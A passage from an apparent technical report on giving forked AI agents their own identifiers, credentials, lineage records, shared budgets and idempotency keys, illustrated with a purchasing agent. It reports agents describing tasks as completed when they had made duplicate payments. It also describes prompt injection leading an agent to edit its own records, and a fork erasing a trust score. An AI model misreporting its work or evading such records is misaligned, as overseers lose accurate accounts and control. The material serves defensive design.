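Most of the runtimes just described give a forked agent a new session or process number, but that number is for the runtime's own use. A supplier or bank sees the identifier the agent presents when it connects. If copies A and B of the purchasing agent both present the source agent's identifier, the supplier can't tell that there are now two agents. The operator therefore has to decide which identifier each copy will present and keep a record of where the copies came from.

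### What an identifier can name

An agent's identifier can refer to the language model, to the agent definition (the instructions, code and tools an operator uses to start agents of one kind), to one running instance, or to the principal. A and B have the same model, definition and principal, so only an identifier for the running instance can distinguish them. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers at this level in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), such as one for a particular chat session. Standards groups and vendors have since mostly adapted the identifiers companies already use for ordinary programs.

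Microsoft Entra Agent ID is part of the system many companies use to manage their accounts. A company creates a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and makes agent identities from it. In Microsoft's example, a company uses a "Sales Assistant Agent" blueprint to make one identity for its North American sales team and another for South America. Each identity has its own number and can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent.

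SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives identifiers to workloads, which are running software such as a payment service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is drafting a general format that also covers SPIFFE's identifiers. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) defines an identifier as a domain, normally one that belongs to the organisation, and a path. The organisation chooses how specific to make the path, which can name a role, one instance of that role, or the exact code by its hash, a short value computed from the code that changes if the code changes.

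Another IETF draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), applies this format to AI agents and requires each agent to have exactly one workload identifier. The token that an agent shows to a service also names any user or system the agent acts for.

| Scheme | Agent definition | Running instance | Principal or accountable party |
|---|---|---|---|
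| Entra Agent ID | Blueprint | Agent identity, which several instances may share | Sponsor |
| Workload identifiers, including SPIFFE | Role or hash of the code | Optional instance number | Organisation's domain |
| IETF draft for AI agents | Optional, within the workload identifier | Workload identifier, if the organisation makes it that specific | User or system named in the token |

None of these schemes has a rule for forking. They provide for replicas, which are several instances started from the same code, but a forked copy also starts with another agent's history. Microsoft's advice could support giving A and B one identity or two. Its planning guide recommends one identity per logical agent, even when the agent has replicas. Separate memories don't justify more identities either, according to Microsoft, because agents typically keep their memories in one store and retrieve them by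 session. But its best practices page tells companies to create a unique identity for each agent instance. The IETF draft for AI agents requires a unique identifier for every agent, which leaves open whether A and B are two agents or two instances of one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not settled the matter. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public what information an agent's identity must include and whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, but they did not ask about forks. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), and NIST plans to produce a practical guide. Two NIST staff argue in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post that draws on the responses, that agents need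 their own identifiers and credentials because sharing credentials makes it hard to establish who did what.

Explicit rules for forks come from research on runtimes, such as the new identities that *Agent libOS* and Zhao and Zhao's protocol require.

### Sharing, keeping or replacing the old identifier

Suppose the source agent's identifier is buyer-17, and both copies keep it. The supplier still sees one customer and doesn't have to update its records. A and B share a reputation, so if A pays late, B may lose its credit terms. A service that allows each agent 100 requests an hour will count their requests together, so the wholesaler can't gain capacity by forking, but A can use up the allowance before B sends any requests.

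Sharing an identifier causes more trouble when something goes wrong. A service's log will show that buyer-17 placed an order, but not which copy did, and blocking buyer-17 stops both. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells identity software, describes the same problem with service accounts, accounts for programs rather than people. The log names only the account, and stopping one agent's run means cutting off everything that uses the account. Rosomakho and Salowey allow instances to share an identifier if the organisation intends to treat them as the same workload for access and auditing. A and B might qualify if they were interchangeable, but not if only A may issue the $600 refund.

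Alternatively, A could keep buyer-17 while B becomes buyer-42, much as a Unix parent process keeps its process ID when it forks. Outsiders can then tell the two copies apart, and each has its own rate limit. However, buyer-17 refers to the source agent before noon and to A afterwards, so anyone reading a log needs to know when the fork happened. A also keeps the source agent's reputation, although B has the same history. The customer who was overcharged $300 might block buyer-17 and then deal with B, which has the same instructions and memory of the transaction.

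Rosomakho and Salowey advise against moving an identifier from one workload to another, because the new holder may gain powers nobody meant to give it and the audit trail may become confusing. They make an exception where the organisation's policy explicitly provides for the change. Whether A is a different workload from the source agent is again a question of identity, but the wholesaler can settle it for this purpose by writing a policy.

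If A becomes buyer-41, B becomes buyer-42 and the wholesaler retires buyer-17, every identifier in a log refers to exactly one agent. But the supplier has no history with either new identifier, and its books show an $800 promise from an agent that no longer exists. A company could escape a poor payment record by forking its agent, and blocking buyer-17 would have no effect on either copy. A service that sets rate limits per identifier would give each of a hundred copies a full allowance.

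A service can avoid most of these problems by tracking reputation and total requests by principal, and using the instance identifier for logs and for blocking individual agents. To do this, it must be able to determine the principal from the identifier. New identifiers also take time to create. Microsoft describes short-lived identities that software creates from a blueprint at runtime and deletes when the session ends, and warns that the time needed to create them is unpredictable.

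Each copy also needs a new secret key, because anyone can type an identifier. Under the IETF drafts, a service should trust an identifier only if it comes in a credential that the service has verified cryptographically. The strongest kinds of credential require the agent to prove that it holds a matching key. If the fork duplicates that key, B can impersonate A. The copies should also reseed their random-number generators before they create new keys, or both could generate the same one.

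Separate identifiers let an operator stop one copy, but sometimes the operator needs to stop every copy with the same fault. Suppose the source agent read an email at 11:00 that contained malicious instructions, and nobody noticed until 3:00. Both copies have the email in their context. In Microsoft Entra, disabling A's identity would leave B running. An administrator can also disable the whole blueprint, but this would prevent every agent made from it from authenticating, including purchasing agents that never saw the email. To stop only the affected agents, the wholesaler must know which ones descend from the source agent's state after 11:00.

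### The lineage record

A lineage record is a protected log that shows which agent each copy came from, when the fork happened and what powers the copy received. If the wholesaler divides the remaining $3,800 between the copies and lets only A issue the refund, the entries could look like this:

| Field | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | buyer-41 | buyer-42 |
| Parent | buyer-17 | buyer-17 |
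| Time of fork | 12:00:00 | 12:00:00 |
| Hash of copied state | 9f3c…a1 | 9f3c…a1 |
| Powers granted | Spend up to $2,000; issue one refund of $600 | Spend up to $1,800 |
| Responsible principal | The wholesaler | The wholesaler |

The hashes match because both copies started from the same state. The runtime should compute the hash before it sends each copy a message identifying which one it is, since that message makes their contexts differ. If the operator keeps the noon checkpoint, an investigator can recompute its hash to confirm that the copies started from it. Without the checkpoint, the hash is of little use because nobody can reconstruct the state from a hash. The entry for powers covers only those each copy had at the start, so the runtime must add an entry whenever someone widens or withdraws a copy's powers. An outsider can use the principal's name to work out whom to contact and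 possibly whom to sue.

Existing audit designs concentrate on delegation rather than descent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes a graph of who passed authority to whom, from a human user through the company that runs the agent to the main agent and its subagents. If the wholesaler grants A and B their powers directly, this graph shows that they have the same principal, but not that they share a past or that an email read by the source agent could affect both. The minimum audit record that Kasselman and colleagues specify includes the agent's identifier, the user or system it acts for, the action requested and the time, but it has no field for a parent, so an operator would have to add one.

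Even delegation is often hard to trace. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace every important action to a human, keep it within what that human authorised, and contest it afterwards.

### Why the agent must not be able to edit it

An agent that could change its own entry could give itself a larger budget or name its sibling as the copy that was allowed to issue the refund. Instructions hidden in a web page or an email can manipulate an agent into doing this even if it has no motive of its own.

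The record also has to be outside the agent's state so that restoring a checkpoint doesn't erase entries. If the runtime stored the record among the agent's files and later restored a checkpoint from 11:00, the entry for the noon fork would disappear. The generation identifier of a virtual machine is outside the snapshot for the same reason. The lineage record also has to outlast any short-lived identities that the operator deletes.

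Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that any alteration leaves a detectable trace. One common method is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that anyone who changes an old entry has to recompute every later hash. The wholesaler controls the log and could still do this, but the change would be detectable if it regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider who keeps it.

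### Why a transcript cannot show which copy acted

The transcripts of copies A and B are identical up to noon, so both include the overcharge. An investigator who read only one transcript would conclude that the copy it came from had overcharged the customer. The lineage record shows that both identifiers date from noon and that the source agent made the charge.

Transcripts can also fail to show what happened after the fork. Suppose A and B both try to pay the same $500 invoice at 12:07, and both lose their connection before the bank replies. Each transcript shows an attempt with no result, while the bank's log shows one payment. If the bank recorded it under buyer-42, the lineage record identifies B. If both copies were still using buyer-17, the bank could not tell them apart. The wholesaler might still work it out from its own logs if the runtime noted which copy sent each request. It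 could match its logs to the bank's using the request number that Kasselman and colleagues include in their minimum audit record.

A signed statement that buyer-41 and buyer-42 both descend from buyer-17 would be enough for the supplier to connect them with the $800 promise. The supplier does not need the full lineage record, which would reveal how many agents the wholesaler runs and what each may spend. Rosomakho and Salowey warn that descriptive identifiers can also reveal how an organisation has set up its systems.

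The supplier would still have to trust that the wholesaler had recorded every fork. If an employee copies the agent's files and keys to another server without using the runtime, the lineage record has no entry for the new copy. The copy's actions will appear in outside logs under the identifier of the agent it came from.

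## Passing credentials and permissions to copies

A bank will accept a payment made with a valid token, whether an employee copied the token to another server or the runtime duplicated it at a fork. The wholesaler therefore needs to give A and B their own credentials and make sure the old ones stop working.

### What a copied token allows

Many online services use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program act on an account without knowing the owner's password. An authorisation server issues the program a token, and the program sends it with each request. The usual kind is the bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012) explain in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* that anyone who possesses a bearer token can use it without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. A copied token therefore gives B the same access as A.

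Saved logins also make it hard for users to withdraw an agent's access or check later what it did. In *Position*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, for keeping the user's logins as browser cookies.

A service can require a program to prove that it holds a private key as well as a token. Under the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the authorisation server ties the token to the program's public key. The program signs a short statement with the matching private key for each request, and the service checks the signature against the public key. Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*, a documentation page for Java developers, gives the main purpose as stopping people from using leaked or stolen tokens. Someone who steals only the token cannot produce the signature, but a fork that copies both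 the token and the private key can.

The operator can keep the key out of the agent. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a separate program, called a wallet, that signs for the agent and never shows it the key. The design is meant to stop attackers from tricking the language model into revealing secrets, but it also means that copying the agent does not copy the key. A and B could still both send requests to the same wallet, so the wallet must tell them apart before it can refuse B something it allows A.

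*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares sharing a credential to telling a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub. You can't shut the friend out without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came in. The report calls this impersonation. In delegation, by contrast, the owner can revoke each party's access separately and trace each use to the party responsible. By this definition, a copied token makes B an impersonator of A, even if the wholesaler wanted both to have access.

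### Replacing the credentials

To turn the impersonation into delegation, the wholesaler can replace the source agent's credentials in the following order:

1. Pause the source agent, and either revoke its old credential or put it on hold where no agent can use it.
2. Copy the agent's state without its tokens and private keys.
3. Create a new key pair for each copy from fresh random data.
4. Issue each copy a credential tied to its own key, with only the powers its work requires.
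5. Set an expiry time for each credential.
6. Send a harmless request with the old credential to check that the service refuses it. Then revoke a trial credential and measure how long it continues to work.
7. Start A and B.

If the wholesaler issued the new credentials before revoking the old one, the old one could still be used to spend the money, and so could any duplicate of it in a checkpoint or log. Revoking the old one first prevents this, but nobody can buy anything during the changeover.

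Whether to revoke or keep the old credential depends on how the service checks the new ones. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a signed token with a budget of $5,000. Atlas uses it to issue narrower tokens to other agents, such as a token with $1,500 for flights. The booking services trace every grant back to the traveller, so the traveller can stop all the agents by revoking Atlas's token.

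If A's and B's credentials descended from the source agent's in this way, revoking the source's credential in step 1 would disable both copies. The wholesaler could avoid this by issuing the new credentials directly from its own account. Or it could keep the old credential on hold and revoke it only if it needs to stop both copies at once.

The wholesaler may also need to replace a credential during the afternoon. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that an OAuth token's contents do not change after the server issues it. To reduce B's powers at 2:00, the wholesaler would have to revoke B's token and issue another. Similarly, when the traveller approves the trip, Atlas revokes the tokens that let the other agents reserve seats and rooms, and issues new ones that let them pay exact amounts.

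A service needs some way to find out about a revocation. If it checks tokens without contacting anyone, according to Subramanian and Sengupta, revocation is extremely hard or impossible. They describe three designs:

| Design | How revocation takes effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | The agent must renew its token, say every five minutes, and the server refuses | Repeated renewals |
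| Checking the chain | The service looks up each earlier grant | More delay as the chain gets longer |
| Cryptographic accumulator | The service compares the token with a published value that represents all valid tokens | Complex cryptography |

Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay from an online check is usually worth accepting. With five-minute tokens, if someone revoked B's access at 3:00, B could keep spending until 3:05. They have not tested the designs, so an operator should measure the delays, as in step 6.

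Expiry makes revocation easier to manage, because a service can delete its record of a revoked token once the token would have expired anyway. Bucci and colleagues recommend expiry partly for this reason. Services still need to be able to revoke tokens before they expire. Expiry is also a poor guide to when the work is finished, because, as Surapani and colleagues note, a token may outlast its task or run out halfway through. If B's token expires after B has ordered goods but before it has paid for them, someone has to decide whether the wholesaler's authorisation still covers the payment.

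### Recording who passed on authority

OAuth has a standard procedure for trading one token for another, called token exchange (RFC 8693). A program presents its token to the authorisation server, can add a second token to identify who will act, and receives a new one. The new token can list the parties through whom the authority passed, in a field called "act". If the source agent obtained a token for B this way, its contents might include:

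```json
{
  "sub": "wholesaler",
  "scope": "orders payments refunds",
  "act": {
    "sub": "buyer-42",
    "act": { "sub": "buyer-17" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" names the party the agent acts for. The outer "act" names the current actor, B, under its new identifier, and the nested "act" names the source agent. If B had kept the old identifier, the chain would list buyer-17 twice, and a reader could not tell the source from the copy.

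The "scope" field lists what B may do. In this example it includes everything the source agent could do, and deleting both "act" entries would not change it. The program can request fewer powers during the exchange, and the authorisation server can require this, but listing the chain of names does not itself reduce B's powers. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, also distinguishes recording a chain of delegates from narrowing their authority at each step.

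The record is also limited as evidence. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as "informational only". In a June version of their draft standard, they propose common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors across several exchanges. Such rules would help an investigator trust the chain, but a genuine chain can still end in a token with all the source agent's powers.

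Ordinary OAuth scopes are often too coarse for the wholesaler. Surapani and colleagues give the example of files.read, which permits reading files without specifying which files, for what task or how many times. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured details about a particular transaction, so the wholesaler could describe a permitted payment more precisely than with the single word "payments".

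### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token whose permissions its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson and colleagues proposed the format in 2014. It relies on a function called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code for a message, but nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key or recover the key from the code.

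Suppose the bank has a secret key *k*. It gives the source agent a macaroon with an identifier, *id*, and a signature:

*s₀* = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

Before the wholesaler's runtime passes the macaroon to B, it adds the restriction "pay approved suppliers only". It uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

*s₁* = HMAC(*s₀*, restriction)

B receives the identifier, the restriction and *s₁*, but not *s₀*. When B asks for a payment, the bank starts from *k* and *id*, recomputes *s₀* and then *s₁*, and compares the result with the signature B sent. If they match, the bank checks that the payment obeys the restriction.

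B can add a second restriction, such as "before 18:00 today", by computing *s₂* = HMAC(*s₁*, second restriction). It can't remove the first restriction, because it would have to present *s₀*, which it can't work out from *s₁*. It can't rewrite that restriction either, because the bank would compute a different *s₁* from the altered text, and B would need *s₀* to match it.

This protection fails if the runtime copies *s₀* from the source agent's memory into B, because B could then ignore the narrower macaroon and use the original. The runtime must therefore add the restriction outside the agent and leave *s₀* out of the copied state. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, so if B is itself forked, both resulting agents can use it.

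The bank must also understand the restrictions. It can't enforce "approved suppliers only" without the list of approved suppliers. According to Bucci and colleagues, checking keyed hashes like these takes less computing than checking a chain of digital signatures. But a service needs the secret *k* to check a macaroon, whereas anyone with the public key can check a digital signature.

### Why limits that are safe separately can add up to too much

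Attenuation means narrowing powers as they pass from one holder to the next. The basic rule is that a copy's powers must be a subset of the source agent's. If the source agent could order from suppliers 1 to 10, copy A might be allowed to order from 1 to 5 and copy B from 4 to 8. Both may order from supplier 4, but this gives neither a power the source agent lacked, because ordering from a supplier does not use up the permission to do so.

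Because money is used up, limiting each child's budget separately is not enough. The source agent had $3,800 left, so the rule allows A and B a limit of $3,800 each. Total spending could then reach $8,800 against the limit of $5,000, because the rule compares each child only with its parent. The wholesaler needs a combined limit of $3,800 for A and B, similar to the combined limit *L3M* applies to model calls.

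The same mistake could happen in the holiday example. Atlas issues tokens to four agents, for flights, hotels, restaurants and local transport. If it gave each agent $1,500, every token would pass the services' check that the budget had shrunk from $5,000, but together the agents could spend $6,000. Subramanian and Sengupta describe no check on the total, so Atlas would have to track it itself.

The simplest solution is to divide the budget. The wholesaler might give A $2,000 and B $1,800. Neither copy then needs to know what the other is doing. The bank still has to record how much each copy has spent, because a token that allows "up to $1,800" doesn't change when B makes a payment. Division can block spending that the wholesaler can afford. If A finds a useful order for $2,500, A has to refuse it even though $3,800 is available. If B stops early, its share sits unused until someone moves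 it.

Alternatively, both copies can draw on one central counter that starts at $3,800. Before each payment, the runtime checks the balance and reserves the amount in a single step. If A reserves $2,500 for its order, $1,300 remains, and the runtime rejects B's request for $1,500. If a payment definitely fails, the runtime returns the reserved amount. A shared counter uses the budget more fully, but neither copy can buy anything while the counter is unavailable, and a faulty copy can spend the whole budget before the other has bought anything. Every payment must also go through the counter. If B has a bank token that works without it, the limit applies only to A.

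The two methods can be combined. For example, the wholesaler could give each copy $1,400 and keep $1,000 in the central counter for whichever copy runs out first. A copy that loses contact with the counter could then still place small orders. If the copies might fork again, the rule has to apply at every fork, so that A's own copies share A's $1,400 instead of receiving $1,400 each.

### AgentCap and Bounded Agents

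Two recent systems put attenuation into practice for AI agents, and their developers tested them against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate between the agent and its tools. The agent must state the purpose of every tool call, and a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for that one kind of action. In the paper's banking policy, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works for one call. The agent must already have permission to check the balance, and the payee's name must appear in a trusted source such as the user's instructions, not just in an email the agent has read.

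An AgentCap agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session. The new token must cover the same action and resource, can't allow more calls or have a longer lifetime, and must allow fewer further transfers. Before each call, the gateway checks that every link in the chain has a valid signature and hasn't been revoked.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 per cent after each suspicious event. After three such events in a row, the score is 0.274 and the system revokes all the agent's powers. If a runtime registered a forked copy as a new agent, the copy would presumably start at 0.8 again, so a fork could erase a record of suspicious behaviour.

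The developers tested AgentCap on two standard collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with two OpenAI models:

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Drop in task completion when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
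| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Attacks succeeded much less often in every setting, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o exploited gaps in the policy, such as a sensitive detail it did not protect. In separate scripted scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated powers or reuse them in an unrelated session.

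None of these tests involved a forked agent. The gateway checks which agent presents a token. It should reject the source's token when presented by a copy, B, that has its own identity and cannot prove that it is the source. It could not tell apart two copies with the same identity and keys. AgentCap's budget counts calls rather than money. Its rule limits each child separately, so a parent with a token for three calls could give three calls to each of two children without breaking the rule.

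Muruaga's system covers a whole chain of agents. An agent's scope lists the resources, actions and kinds of data it may use, along with combinations of actions that it must not perform in one session. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential files or to send email outside the company, but not to do both in the same session. When an agent passes authority to a new one, the system keeps only the permissions that both the parent's scope and the new agent's role allow, and it applies the prohibitions from both.

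The new agent also inherits the amount its parent has already used. Muruaga proves that an agent therefore never has more budget left than its parent had:

child's limit − amount used ≤ parent's limit − amount used.

Muruaga's budgets measure things such as potential damage and computing cost, but the same rule applied to money would stop a runtime from resetting B's record of the $1,200 already spent. It would not stop the overspending a fork makes possible. A and B would each start with a limit of $5,000 and $1,200 used, so each would satisfy the inequality and have $3,800 left. The proof follows one chain from parent to child and does not add up the spending of siblings. To cover forks, the system would have to charge both copies' spending to one shared counter.

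In 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, the system allowed or refused every action as intended. To simulate an agent fully controlled by an attacker, Muruaga also inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Across 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, the success rate of attempts to send data or money to an outsider fell from 75–100 per cent to zero. For attempts to manipulate records, such as changing a scheduled payment, it fell from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. These results depend on a complete list of prohibited combinations. In a test on InjecAgent, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9 per cent.

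The system tracks past actions only within a session, which could be a serious gap for forked agents. In one of Muruaga's tests, the system allowed an attacker to read the data in one session and send it out in another. Many runtimes give each copy a new session, so A could read a confidential price list and B could email it to a competitor, even though neither is allowed to do both. The copies would need a shared history of actions as well as a shared budget.

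Both systems are fast. Muruaga's full check took no more than 0.24 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases, and AgentCap verified a three-step chain in about 0.15 milliseconds. But Muruaga measured one request at a time on an otherwise idle computer. The guarantee about prohibited combinations requires the system to handle requests one after another, so many copies would have to queue. Muruaga did not measure how long they would wait.

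### Narrow permissions, failed tasks and requests for approval

Narrow permissions also block legitimate work. Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 AgentDojo tasks that included an attack. The share of completed tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. The loss was larger in the banking tasks, which are the closest to the purchasing agent's work. Completion of those tasks fell from 68.8 per cent to 50.0 per cent without approvals, and to 58.8 per cent with them.

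Approvals recovered only some of the lost work, even though they came from a simulated person who is always available and never gets bored. Bucci and colleagues warn of "May I?" fatigue, in which users who receive too many requests click OK without thinking and eventually grant broad permissions to stop the interruptions. Forking could make this worse, because a manager at the wholesaler may receive requests from two copies working on similar orders.

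How the operator writes the restrictions matters as well as how many there are. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, which has a language model write the policy for each task. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 78.35 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap and 68.04 per cent under Progent. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. AgentCap accepted any value a trusted source supported, and also stopped more attacks. For the wholesaler, this suggests checking that a payee is on its supplier list instead of predicting each invoice.

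Surapani and colleagues recommend matching the check to the risk: a narrow token for low-risk reading, a check by the service for medium-risk actions, and a person's approval for high-risk ones such as payments and deletions. Applied strictly, this would require a person to approve every invoice the purchasing agent pays. A workable compromise could let each copy pay known suppliers within its share of the budget and require approval for new payees and unusually large amounts.

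Bucci and colleagues also advise against forbidding agents to pass on their permissions. An agent that can't issue a narrower credential can still share its own or forward another agent's requests, and then the log records only the first agent. If A needs a helper to buy $200 of packaging, it is safer for the wholesaler to let A issue a $200 credential, deducted from A's own share, than to have the helper use A's credential, which gives access to the full $2,000.

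## Preventing copies from repeating actions and reusing approvals

Separate credentials and a shared budget limit what copies A and B can spend, but they don't stop both copies from doing the same job. A and B could each pay the same $500 invoice with valid credentials and stay within the limits. The wholesaler also needs a way to ensure each action happens only once, even if two agents have it on their task lists.

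### Effects that a restore leaves in place

As the laptop purchase showed, restoring a checkpoint does not undo the agent's external actions. If the purchasing agent pays an invoice at 11:20 and the runtime then restores a checkpoint from 11:00, the agent's records show the invoice as unpaid. A fork can also lead to a repeated payment, even without a restore. If the source agent sends a payment at 11:59 and the bank has not replied when the agent is forked at noon, both copies have a record of a payment with no result, and both may retry it.

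A second action, called a compensating action, can sometimes reverse the first. *Planarian* uses compensating actions to roll back remote services. A proxy, a program between the agent and the service, intercepts every request. The prototype handles commands to SQL databases. Before each change, the proxy saves the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows the command added. To roll back, it restores the saved rows and deletes the added ones, starting with the latest command. It blocks any command it could not reverse.

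This works only if nobody else changes the same data, which *Planarian* assumes. Suppose A sells 10 units and lowers the stock record from 100 to 90, and then B sells 5 and lowers it to 85. If the proxy rolled back A's sale by restoring the saved figure of 100, it would erase B's sale too. *Planarian* also cuts a forked copy off from the remote service unless the service can give each copy its own branch of the data, as the databases Neon and Dolt can. B therefore could not use an ordinary stock database. The prototype also cannot reverse payments or emails. In a test with 50 database tasks, the system added 3 per cent to the completion time.

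Even a successful reversal may not undo all the effects of an action. A customer refunded for a duplicate charge may already have gone overdrawn, and nobody can make a supplier forget an email. The wholesaler therefore has to prevent copies from repeating such actions.

### How idempotency keys prevent repeated requests

When a payment request gets no reply, the agent cannot tell whether the request or only the reply was lost. It may pay twice if it tries again, or not at all if it gives up. An idempotency key solves this problem by labelling the request so that the server can recognise a repeat. If A sends a payment with the key "invoice-3071", the server makes the payment and stores the result under that key. If A sends the request again with the same key, the server returns the stored result instead of paying again. The payment company Stripe rejects the repeat if other details, such as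 the amount, have changed.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that keys are sufficient to make an action happen exactly once. If the server acts on each key at most once, an agent can safely resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer. Resending ensures that the payment happens at least once, and the key prevents it from happening twice.

Without a key, an agent can check its bank records before it tries again, but this does not always work. Li compares a request that never reached the bank with one that is delayed. Until the delayed request arrives, the agent sees no reply and no payment on record in both cases. An agent that would resend a lost request will therefore also resend a delayed one, and pay twice. Waiting longer before checking helps only if the agent knows the maximum delay.

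Li tested nine recent models on simulated services for tasks such as billing customers and sending email, with instructions to do everything exactly once. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six most capable models repeated the action in only 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked first. When the request was delayed, they repeated it in 56 per cent. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74 per cent of runs, and the agent received no error. After Li changed the services so that every non-repeatable operation accepted a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent.

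Keys were also faster than waiting. In a test with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that assumed a maximum delay of one hour got 84 per cent of runs right and took about 50 minutes per run. Keys that the software attached automatically got 94 per cent right and took a minute and a half per run.

Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because agents omitted the key or changed it on the retry. Of the retries after a delayed request, 432 reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. In 56 others, the first request had no key, and 68 per cent of these led to duplicates. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both actions happened twice. Operators can't rely on agents to report these errors, since agents described the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs that contained a duplicate.

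### Why a restored agent may write a different key

Li's agents usually reused a key because they could still see it in their context, but restoring a checkpoint can remove the key from that context. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number, which the bank uses to detect duplicates, and completes the transfer. Then the agent crashes, and the runtime restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank doesn't recognize the number, so it treats the request as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

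The bank's duplicate check worked as designed, but it relied on the caller to send the same request both times. Programmers can ensure this in an ordinary program, for instance by saving any random values it uses. A language model writes the request again after each restore, and the wording can differ even when the operator sets the model's randomness to zero, because of rounding differences in the graphics processors. Cloned virtual machines had the opposite problem, where two runs produced the same random number when they needed different ones.

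Zheng and colleagues found reports of such problems in all 12 agent frameworks they examined, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's ADK and Claude Code. In one report, a CrewAI agent sent its emails again. Another described repeated charges in n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Most of the evidence is bug reports and forum posts, and some of it concerns faults other than restores, such as tools that ran twice after a user approved them. The survey therefore shows that repeated actions are a widespread problem, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

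The team also ran an experiment with Claude Code, using the language model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked reference numbers. They saved a checkpoint just before the payment and restored it afterwards. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials, but never in 10 trials without checkpoints, so the restore caused the second payment. Ten trials with one model and one simulated bank can't show how often a real agent would pay twice, especially as a real runtime might save its checkpoint at a different point.

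Li suggests one fix, in which the runtime keeps a single key for each intended action and substitutes it for whatever key the model writes on a retry. To protect against restores and forks as well, the runtime would have to store these keys outside the agent's state and use the same ones for A and B. Then if both copies tried to pay invoice 3071, the bank would receive the same key twice.

The runtime must also detect when two requests are for the same action. The payee and the amount may not be enough, because the wholesaler could owe one supplier $500 on each of two invoices. An invoice number would distinguish the two payments, but not every action has such a number.

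Zheng and colleagues propose giving this decision to a second language model. A program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call. After a restore, the second model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, the program would return the earlier result. If the purpose was different, it would block the call until someone declared a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues have not evaluated this remedy, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. Such a mistake could leave one of the two $500 invoices unpaid.

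### One refund approval in two copies

Suppose the approval for the $600 refund is a digitally signed token, and the fork copied it to both A and B. A makes the refund at 1:00, and B tries to make it again at 2:00.

If the payment service checks only the signature, it will make the second refund, because B's token is genuine. In Zheng and colleagues' ACRFence experiment, a simulated service of this kind accepted a used approval in both attempts after a restore. A service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. Such a list also offers some protection against people who deliberately misuse a restore function.

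*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) shows that a list of used tokens does not always prevent an approval from being reused. Agents sometimes request a replacement token, for example after a crash or a lost reply. If the approval service tracks only tokens, it may issue B a new one based on the manager's original decision. The new token is not on the list, so the payment service accepts it.

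| What the services keep track of | B uses its copy of the token | B requests a replacement token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, they check only the signature | Second refund | Second refund |
| Which tokens agents have used | Refused | Second refund |
| Whether an agent has used the manager's decision | Refused | Refused |

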